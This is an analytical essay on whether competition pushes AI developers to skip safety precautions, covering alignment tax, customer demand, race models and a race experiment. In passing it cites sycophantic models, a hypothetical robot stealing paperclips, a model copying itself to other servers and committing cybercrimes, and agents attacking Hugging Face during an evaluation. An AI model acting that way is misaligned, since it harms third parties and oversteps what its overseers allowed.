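The testing costs the developer $40 million and saves it $15 million, so a developer that cares only about profit skips it and is $25 million better off. But the testing would save everyone together $67.5 million, well over the $40 million it costs the developer. The cost to everyone together is probably lower than $40 million, because the rival gains the $30 million in sales that the developer loses.

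The tested model works exactly as well as the untested one, so the performance tax in this example is zero. The developer decides against testing because the delay would let a rival take sales from it. Without a rival, it would run the tests out of self-interest, since they directly cost $10 million and save it $15 million.

A real developer might be even less willing to test, because the costs are certain and the benefit is hard to see. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that companies may wish after a failure that they had paid for precautions, but beforehand they find it easier to imagine a rival moving faster or the precautions proving unnecessary. In the example, the untested model causes no serious accident 98% of the time, and in those cases a manager who had paid for the tests would have $40 million of costs and no visible benefit.

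### The case for driving the tax to zero

As markovial and Dakara explain, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to make developers or governments willing to pay it. The other is to reduce it until developers would pay it anyway. Technical optimists hope for the second. If the tax is low enough, developers will adopt the safe method without laws or enforcement, and it can spread to developers in countries that would never have signed an agreement.

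The record gives some reason for optimism about reducing the tax. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and they removed most of the tax they had found. Sun and colleagues kept reasoning scores almost level within two years of Huang and colleagues' discouraging result. Some methods also need little extra engineering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, and its method only adds synthetic data to a model's existing training data. The effect on general abilities was marginal.

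Even some economic analysis now leaves out the performance tax. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that investing more in safety never makes an AI model less useful. In the paper, a company first chooses its preferred balance of safety and usefulness, and more training data only helps it reach that balance more accurately. But the data still costs money, and the analysis covers only lower-impact errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, not catastrophes.

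*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that methods for reducing the alignment tax worked but that "a slight drawback still exists". Whether that drawback matters depends on the market. If Leike is right that a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, a 1% tax is probably bearable for most developers.

He also describes a use of AI in which a very high tax would be bearable. Suppose a company uses AI to do the alignment research for its next model, and that with unaligned AI this research would cost 1% of the model's development budget. A 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Customers wouldn't be comparing this AI with a competitor's, so its lost performance would hardly matter. Leike warns that delay would still matter, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind.

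### Why delay is the hardest part to remove

A developer can shorten some tests by spending more. A search that needs 4,000 tester-hours takes five people 100 working days and fifty people ten, if they work eight-hour days and don't repeat one another's work. Automated testers can work through the night. A developer can also start testing early versions of a model while still training the final one.

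Other tests cannot be shortened this way. If an agent's job takes a week, one complete trial takes about a week, however many copies run alongside it. If the trial reveals a fault, the developer has to fix it before running the trial again, so three rounds take about three weeks. A simulation can shorten the waits for people to reply, but it cannot show how people's habits change after a month with a product. Developers can learn that only from a month with real users, which is one reason to release a product in stages.

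Leike gives another reason to doubt that the delay will keep shrinking. It fell from nine months to three because a known process was repeated, but he expects more capable models to need new methods, particularly once they do work that people struggle to check. The first attempt at each new method would again be slow. Automated research may have shortened those first attempts since he wrote the essay several years ago, but developers now also have to test agents on much longer jobs.

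Research also can't directly control how much a day of delay costs. Askell and colleagues note that a company that arrives first can secure scarce chips, data and staff, and can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch. They add that this can matter even if the race has no end, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Two weeks of testing might cost almost nothing when the nearest rival is a year behind, but a great deal when it is a week behind. In the invented example, even if the tests were free, the developer would lose $30 million in sales to save $15 million, provided the tests took the same time and the rival still did not wait.

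## How far customers' demand for reliable AI pays for accident research

In the invented example, the rival's untested model took $30 million in sales because customers bought whichever model arrived first. They might have waited if they had known which developer was testing. Suppose the other people who stood to save money from the tests, $52.5 million in total, were all customers who understood the odds. The tests left the developer $25 million worse off, so it would have broken even if those customers had paid it a little under half of what they saved.

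The argument's third premise is that customers do not pay for enough precautions. The counterargument is that companies fund reliability research for profit, because unreliable products lose buyers.

### Reliability as a selling point

Training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, is the best example of research that improved both a product and its safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that this training reduced harmful and biased outputs and was "instrumental" in the commercial deployment of language models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) say in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. No law required the companies to do this work, but they had a commercial reason to do it, because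 a chatbot that insults its users or ignores their questions is hard to sell.

The same method also shows a weakness of relying on customers. A model trained to please the people who rate its answers can become sycophantic, which Strauss and colleagues list among the dangerous side effects that alignment research has overlooked. Customers may enjoy being flattered, so the developer will not necessarily see the problem in its sales figures.

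Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI more responsibility only after it has performed well in less critical work. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They predict that market forces will lead companies to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

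Narayanan and Kapoor say that market forces will be enough to make companies take precautions in many cases, and that regulation should fill the gaps. They also say that races to the bottom on safety have been very common historically, and cite meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. In their account, companies in these industries raced because they could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and stopped once regulation made them bear those costs. So Narayanan and Kapoor reject the third premise for many uses of AI but accept the sixth, that institutions can remove the pressure to cut precautions.

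### What business users do with unreliable agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides some evidence on what businesses want. In its survey, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in developing agents. Another 17% ranked compliance first, and 3% ranked governance first.

These teams often use an unreliable agent anyway and limit the damage it can do. Some let the agent read data but not change it. For example, an agent that investigates a computer fault writes a report and leaves the repair to an engineer. Other teams run rule-based checks before an agent's changes take effect, or offer the agent only to their own employees, who can spot its mistakes. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the same research, reports that the sample was 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, and that 68%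 of the agents take at most ten steps before a person has to step in.

This gives AI developers a good commercial reason to improve reliability. An agent that needs help every ten steps saves much less labour than one that needs help every thousand. But businesses that can contain an agent's mistakes can buy it before anyone fixes them. The research covers agents already in use, so it reveals little about buyers who tried one and gave up. It also dates from 2025, and users may trust newer models with longer tasks.

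### The four self-driving companies

To show that safety can pay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars.

| Company | Approach to safety, in their account | Commercial result when they wrote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment and voluntary transparency | Ahead of Cruise, with the best safety results of the four |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment and worse safety results | About to shut down |
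| Uber | A notoriously lax safety culture | Forced to sell its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive; critics accuse it of using customers as beta testers | Facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, final cost unknown |

They believe that safety contributed to these results. This is plausible, but four companies are a small sample and differ in many ways besides safety.

It is less clear that customers were responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. According to The Fulcrum, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and Cruise withheld video of the incident from regulators. The victim of Uber's fatal crash was not a passenger either. Some passengers may avoid a company that injures pedestrians, but losing a licence stops sales to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", though it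 looks larger in Cruise's case.

Even the safest company has caused problems for people who were not its customers. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes a power cut in San Francisco that put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, so cars stood still at dark intersections while other drivers steered round them.

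### Tsoy's model of a market for safety

Tsoy works out how much safety companies in a competitive market would pay for when accidents cost them money. For example, several travel agencies might use one provider's language model to answer customers. The model lowers their costs but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these errors by paying for more safety training data.

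The provider first decides how much safety data to train on. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Apart from the provider's fee, an agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when nobody has added any safety data. The agency's own data is *k*, and the provider's is *n*, counted so that *n* = 1 means no additional data. The exponent *ρ* is less than 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to an agency than data about its own business. A larger *β* means that accidents fall faster as data accumulates.

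Each agency adds data until a little more would cost as much as it saves. An agency with lower costs can also take customers from the others, which it counts as a gain even though the industry as a whole gains nothing. Competition therefore leads agencies to buy more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

In Tsoy's formulas, an agency's gain from lowering its costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

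(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and *γ* = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. For every dollar one agency gains, the other four together lose about 57 cents.

The table applies the formulas to five agencies with *β* = 1, in cases where agencies add some safety data of their own. It gives the total safety data behind each agency's service, with the amount that maximises industry profit set at 100.

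| Similarity of services (*γ*) | Maximises industry profit | Agencies choose | Maximises market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 153 | 158 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 191 | 176 |

Market welfare here means companies' profits plus what consumers gain from buying the product, excluding harm that accidents do directly to consumers. By that measure, agencies with very similar services invest too much in safety. When Tsoy adds harm to consumers, the best level of investment usually rises, but it can fall if much of the harm is a kind training cannot remove. This is because safer service is cheaper to provide, so agencies sell more of it and cause more of the remaining harm.

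Adding competitors does not necessarily make the product safer. With *γ* = 0.5, going from two agencies to five reduces the safety data behind each service by about 17%. Each agency makes fewer sales, so it gains less from lowering its cost per sale.

The provider's data helps every agency at once, but the provider buys it before negotiating fees and then receives only part of the benefit, so it buys too little. When the agencies pay by subscription and still add their own data, a provider with enough bargaining power to keep half of the gains buys only about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry, if *ρ* is 0.5. The agencies would be better off paying it to buy more, but they negotiate separately and so don't reach that deal.

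In this case the agencies make up the shortfall, so spending is duplicated but accidents do not increase. Safety suffers when the best amount of provider data is more than the agencies would collect themselves. Having several providers changes little. If agencies find it hard to switch providers, Tsoy expects fees to fall and safety investment to stay the same.

Tsoy's model is good evidence against the claim that competition always makes companies neglect safety. But he excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. He also assumes that AI never gives one company enough of an advantage to drive its competitors out. This assumption excludes the races that worry Askell and colleagues, in which arriving first brings a large reward.

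The results also depend on *b*, the cost of accidents to the companies. If an accident harms a stranger, but the agency pays no fine and its reputation doesn't suffer, *b* is zero. Tsoy's formulas imply that neither the agency nor the provider buys additional safety data in that case. Because *b* can include fines, some of the demand for safety in the model may come from regulators rather than customers.

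### Product accidents and third-party accidents

Trout (2025), of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* where customers' demand for reliable AI is likely to be strongest. He distinguishes product accidents, which harm the customer, from third-party accidents (his term is "non-product accidents"), which harm somebody else. He gives an AI example for each combination of victim and scale.

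| | Product accident | Third-party accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer suffers minor harm after taking a model's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody else's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare (over $100 million) | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down the customer's core platform | A model copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

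In the simplest economic models, where customers know the risks, a company can charge more for a safer product even if no court would hold it liable for accidents. It cannot charge third parties for their added safety, so harm to them costs it money only through lawsuits, fines or a loss of reputation.

Some accidents harm both customers and third parties. When a coding agent's bug shuts down a bank's platform, the bank will demand a better agent, but it may ignore losses to other businesses that depend on its payments. Its demand still partly protects those businesses, since the same fix prevents both kinds of loss. However, Trout considers market discipline insufficient for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties.

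Trout also identifies a problem with safety research that improves the product, which is that most of its cost comes before the first sale. Suppose research costs $10 million and lets a company charge $1 more per sale. A single company with 20 million sales would make $10 million after paying for the research. If four companies split the same market equally, a company that paid for the research alone would gain only $5 million in revenue and lose $5 million overall. The four could still afford the research together, but each would prefer to wait for another company to pay for it and then copy the results.

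### Faults that buyers cannot see

Customers can pay for reliability only if they can recognise it. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, mostly to other businesses. All were affiliated with one startup accelerator, so they do not represent the industry. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, and nine relied solely on inspecting a small set of model examples by hand. A product could pass on all 50 of 50 examples and still have a failure rate of almost 6%. Companies that test so little cannot tell customers much about how reliable their products are.

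Customers quickly learn about frequent mistakes by using the product, but they almost never see rare disasters. Suppose an agent causes a disaster once in 10 million tasks and each customer gives it 1,000 tasks a year. A customer would wait 10,000 years, on average, to see one. No customer could tell this agent from one that is ten times safer, even though a million customers would together suffer about 100 disasters a year.

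Reputation can help, because customers hear about accidents that happen to others. Trout reports that economists find reputation can often substitute for direct information, but less so when many companies sell similar products. It also works poorly when nobody can say what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's main counterexample to self-driving cars is social media. People can usually attribute a car crash to a faulty car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces probably failed in the case of social media, and they expect some future uses of AI to resemble it more than transport.

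Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that customers may abandon a company too late to prevent a disaster. If one company's agent controlled nearly every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and leaving the company would not bring that data back. They regard such concentrated power as a bigger problem than the accident itself.

### Accidents before there is a customer

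Some accidents happen before a model goes on sale. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the model being tested. The gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe offers little protection here, because the harm comes during the tests that are supposed to decide whether the model is ready.

A developer that uses a new model internally is, in effect, its own customer. It will want to fix an agent that deletes its engineers' files, but an agent that attacks another company's computers may not disrupt the developer's own work.

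The developer still has to worry about its reputation, but Trout points out that an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that caused it would bear only part of that loss, and its competitors would bear the rest, however careful they had been.

### Which safety topics company researchers publish

If customers pay for accident research, companies can be expected to do more research on faults that customers notice than on faults that mostly affect other people. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. After adjusting for joint authorship, such work made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies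 concentrated on alignment and testing before release.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts for words associated with risks in actual use. The last two columns below show their counts adjusted for the greater number of papers from universities.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
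| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Relative to their total output, companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. This fits the theory that companies research the problems their customers care about, since customers notice when a model invents a fact, while misinformation often harms people who never used the model. The theory fits medicine and finance less well, because companies published relatively less on them even though hospitals and banks are customers too. Universities may publish more on medicine because they employ more medical researchers.

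The counts are rough because a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and companies keep some of their research private. Neither the original paper nor the 2026 journal version includes anything published after March 2025.

How much safety research companies appear to do also depends on the definition. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 safety papers from companies, before adjusting for joint authorship. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted only papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024, according to IAPS, the think tank that published the study. That count may be too low. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's (2024) post about the study, Arthur Conmy said the study's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work in his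 field, which is the study of how AI models work internally.

Companies also have reasons besides customer demand to do this research. Strauss and colleagues attribute the emphasis on alignment and testing partly to commercial motives and partly to researchers' long-standing concern about existential risk. They criticise that concern for drawing attention away from harms that are already happening, but it may also lead companies to study rare catastrophes that few customers would pay them to prevent. That research depends on the convictions of the people who run and staff the companies, and it could shrink if they left or changed their minds.

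## Why rivals cut precautions: models and an experiment

The argument's fourth premise is that when one company skips a test, its competitors skip precautions too, even if their staff want to prevent accidents. Much of the case for this premise comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

### The invented example with two firms

In the invented example, one developer decided whether to test, and its rival did not test. Suppose the rival faces the same choice with the same figures. If both test, neither gets ahead, so neither loses sales. Each pays $10 million for the tests and saves $15 million in expected accident costs, a gain of $5 million. If only one tests, it still gains that $5 million but loses $30 million in sales to the other. The table compares each firm's result with what it would get if neither tested.

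| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | Firm +$5 million, rival +$5 million | Firm −$25 million, rival +$30 million |
| **Firm skips** | Firm +$30 million, rival −$25 million | Both $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is $25 million better off if it skips testing. The same is true of the rival, so both skip, and each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Other people lose the $105 million that testing by both firms would have saved them.

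This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or wrong about the risk. But the result depends on the $30 million. If being the only one to test cost a firm less than $5 million in sales, it would do better to test whatever its rival did. Ordinary competition is therefore not enough to support the fourth premise, which requires a race where a short delay is expensive.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

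Real developers can also test a little less without skipping tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team chooses how much safety to give up.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

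Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

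*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own corner-cutting only if it wins. With more teams, it wins less often, so cutting corners is less likely to hurt it but still improves its chances by the same amount. Enmity adds to the danger by making losing worse. A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because differences in ability then mostly decide the winner and a team gains little by taking risks.

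The table applies the formulas to a race with *μ* = 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that learns only its own capability cuts corners if it turns out to be weak. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If it took more precautions, the second team would gain by taking more risk to overtake it. Two teams that know they are evenly matched therefore take hardly any precautions.

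The rows with lower enmity show that full information is not always worse than private information. Full information is worse if ability matters more. With *μ* = 2, two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Adding teams does not always raise the risk either. With *μ* = 4, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five is rarely weak.

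Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also gives the whole prize to the team with the highest score, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* changes this so that a small lead only makes winning somewhat more likely. Such races are generally less dangerous. Information about rivals can then help, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard, although teams that learn they are close still cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public information is more dangerous than private information holds only when a small lead greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

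### Han and colleagues' race of many steps

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many steps. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays for precautions at every step. An unsafe developer moves faster, at speed *s*, and pays nothing for precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of a setback is *p* for a developer that never takes precautions, and proportionately lower for one that sometimes does. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, which is shared if developers finish together.

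Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. The developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate their best strategy. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others take them at first and then copy their rival's previous move.

When the prize is large and near, two thresholds decide the outcome. If everyone is unsafe, the developers finish *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. As a group they would do better to be safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that

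*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safety does not spread at that point, however, because an unsafe developer still beats a safe one. Consider how each does against one safe opponent and one unsafe opponent. The unsafe developer wins a whole prize from the first race and half a prize from the second. The safe developer wins half a prize and then nothing. This threefold advantage raises the threshold at which safe behaviour spreads to

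*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of a setback without precautions | Better for developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

So safe development can prevail without intervention, but only if developers that take no precautions would lose everything more than 75% of the time. Even if unsafe developers were only 1% faster, the upper threshold would still be about 67%, because in this model too, the developer with the slightest lead wins the whole prize.

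Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful in the middle zone, unnecessary above it and possibly harmful below it, where it would slow development that benefits the group. That last conclusion needs care because the group consists only of developers. The results also hold when a setback hurts other developers in the race, but the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

The thresholds change when the prize is far away, because the benefit from each step then matters more than the prize. With a 60% chance of a setback, unsafe developers come to dominate when the prize is near, but safe and conditionally safe ones do better when it is distant. AI companies today fall between these cases, since they earn money from current products and some also hope to be first to AGI. The more they and their investors care about current sales, the less the near-prize results apply to them.

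### More firms with the same resources

Unlike the previous two models, the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety make a catastrophe less likely but delay AGI.

They find that when the same total money and computing power is split among more firms, competition leads the firms to shift some of it from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Because the total is fixed in this comparison, the added danger comes entirely from that shift.

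They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, because catastrophes become too likely. Firms continue to race even then. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win.

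The same cutoff number of firms determines whether giving every firm more resources increases or reduces the danger, though AGI arrives sooner either way. According to UChicago News, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and focuses on how large it is. The agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they all assume that being first is very valuable. They show what would follow from that assumption but can't confirm it.

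### Whether a shared catastrophe would deter the racers

One objection to Dziuda's explanation is that if a company would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, it has a strong reason to be careful, and a stronger one the worse the catastrophe would be.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, firms cut precautions even though a disaster would hurt them all equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model leaves every firm with a payoff of zero.

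Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to deploy. In his model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. If the leader's AGI causes global ruin, the other player is ruined too, so waiting offers no protection. The loss from ruin therefore appears in the payoffs for both deploying and waiting, and cancels out when a player compares them. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region, because deploying has an expected loss under more conditions while the incentive to deploy stays the same.

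Other models have more hopeful results. Tan describes a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an intermediate level of danger can lead both firms to race or both to hold back.

A change to the invented example shows how both answers can be right. Suppose an accident would now cost each firm $4 billion, whichever firm caused it, and only the first system released could cause one. If the rival is going to skip the tests, a firm does better to skip them too. Testing would cost it $10 million plus $30 million in lost sales, and the risk would stay at 2% because the rival's untested system would come out first. If the rival is going to test, the firm does better to test, because skipping would gain it $40 million but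 raise the risk from 0.5% to 2%, adding $60 million to its expected losses. So each firm does whatever it expects the other to do, and this would still be true if the accident were ten times as costly.

This fits Tan's explanation of why he disagrees with Abraham, Kavner and Moon. They study players who have not yet chosen whether to race, while he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating.

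His result also assumes that a firm can't reduce the danger by itself. If each firm's system instead carries a separate risk of a $4 billion accident, testing saves a firm $60 million and costs it $40 million whatever its rival does, so it tests. The threat of a shared catastrophe therefore deters carelessness much better when every careless system adds to the danger than when the first careless system creates all of it.

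All of this assumes that companies judge the danger correctly. A company that thinks catastrophe very unlikely will not hold back just because the catastrophe would be severe. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. If that is correct, some developers are racing against their own interests, and better information might slow them down without any new rule. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of catastrophe. In the invented example too, whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma can depend on that probability.

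### What reputation adds

A second objection is that customers will punish a company that gets caught skipping precautions. In the two-firm game, a firm gains $25 million more by skipping tests than by testing. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that customers find out, and that the firm would then lose $120 million in sales. The expected penalty is $30 million, which is enough to make the firm test.

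The risk to a firm's reputation deters it from skipping tests only if customers can switch to a better product. If both firms skip the tests and both get caught, neither has a tested product to offer, and the penalty could be much smaller. Reputation may therefore keep both firms testing if they already do, without getting them to start if neither does.

Han and colleagues include a simple version of reputation, in which an unsafe developer may be found out at any step. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes customers then refusing to adopt its product. But the developer loses only its benefit from that step and can still win the final prize. When the prize is large and near, this loss hardly matters. In their main analysis of that case, Han and colleagues set the chance of exposure at 50% per step, and unsafe developers still took over in the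 middle zone. When the prize is far off, a high enough chance of exposure makes unsafe development rare.

A scandal that permanently deprived a company of its licence or its best customers would be a stronger deterrent than this. Cruise's loss of its licence suggests that such penalties exist, though they depend on somebody finding out.

### An experiment with paired players

People may not behave as any of these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this in an online game.

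Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis used 338. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

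The more often a winner had played Unsafe, the greater their risk of losing all their earnings from the race. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Playing Unsafe half the time halved it. The loser faced no such risk, and nobody outside the game could be harmed.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, participants in both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choices among gambles did not predict unsafe play.

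The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results differed from their model. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the earlier results is hard to interpret because the 10% group had a different mix of nationalities and played months later. It was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, apparently by mistake.

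One reason for so much unsafe play may be that a tiny lead earned the full prize, as in the models by Armstrong and Han. If a rival always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, a player who makes that one move has only a 10% chance of a setback and wins 100 points instead of 50.

The findings in the paper's title and conclusions come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The clearest finding is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe just after the other player had done so. Their odds of doing so were roughly twice as high in the main analyses (*p* = 0.001 and 0.002 in the two fullest versions), but the evidence was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance (*p* = 0.057).

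The evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe play is weaker still. After rounds in which both sides had played safe, participants who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe next. This difference was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113), and the simpler analyses, if anything, suggested the opposite. The effect is a reasonable hypothesis for another experiment, but the paper's title states it too confidently.

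Even the stronger result does not show that one player's unsafe move caused the other's, because both moves depended on everything earlier in the game. More importantly for the fourth premise, no comparison group played alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

The experiment also provides very little evidence about companies. The participants were individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5 in a session of about 20 minutes. An AI company has lawyers, safety staff, investors and a reputation to protect, and it may face several rivals for years. These differences could make companies more or less careful than the participants. Language models are no substitute for human participants either. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), researchers gave the same game to leading models, which played more extreme strategies than people had.

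## Whether better safety methods slow a race or feed it

The argument's fifth premise is that better methods do not by themselves remove the pressure to skip precautions. The invented example shows how they could remove it. A firm that tests while its rival skips testing bears $40 million in costs, including $30 million in lost sales, and saves only $15 million. If research cut the tests to a quarter of their current cost and time, and lost sales shrank in proportion to the delay, the total cost would fall to $10 million, which is less than the firm saves. The table compares each firm's result with what it would get if neither tested.

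| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | Firm +$12.5 million, rival +$12.5 million | Firm +$5 million, rival +$7.5 million |
| **Firm skips** | Firm +$7.5 million, rival +$5 million | Both $0 |

Each firm is now $5 million better off if it tests, whatever its rival does, so both firms test without any law or agreement. A technical remedy can therefore be enough, and the fifth premise is false if it means that better methods never remove the pressure.

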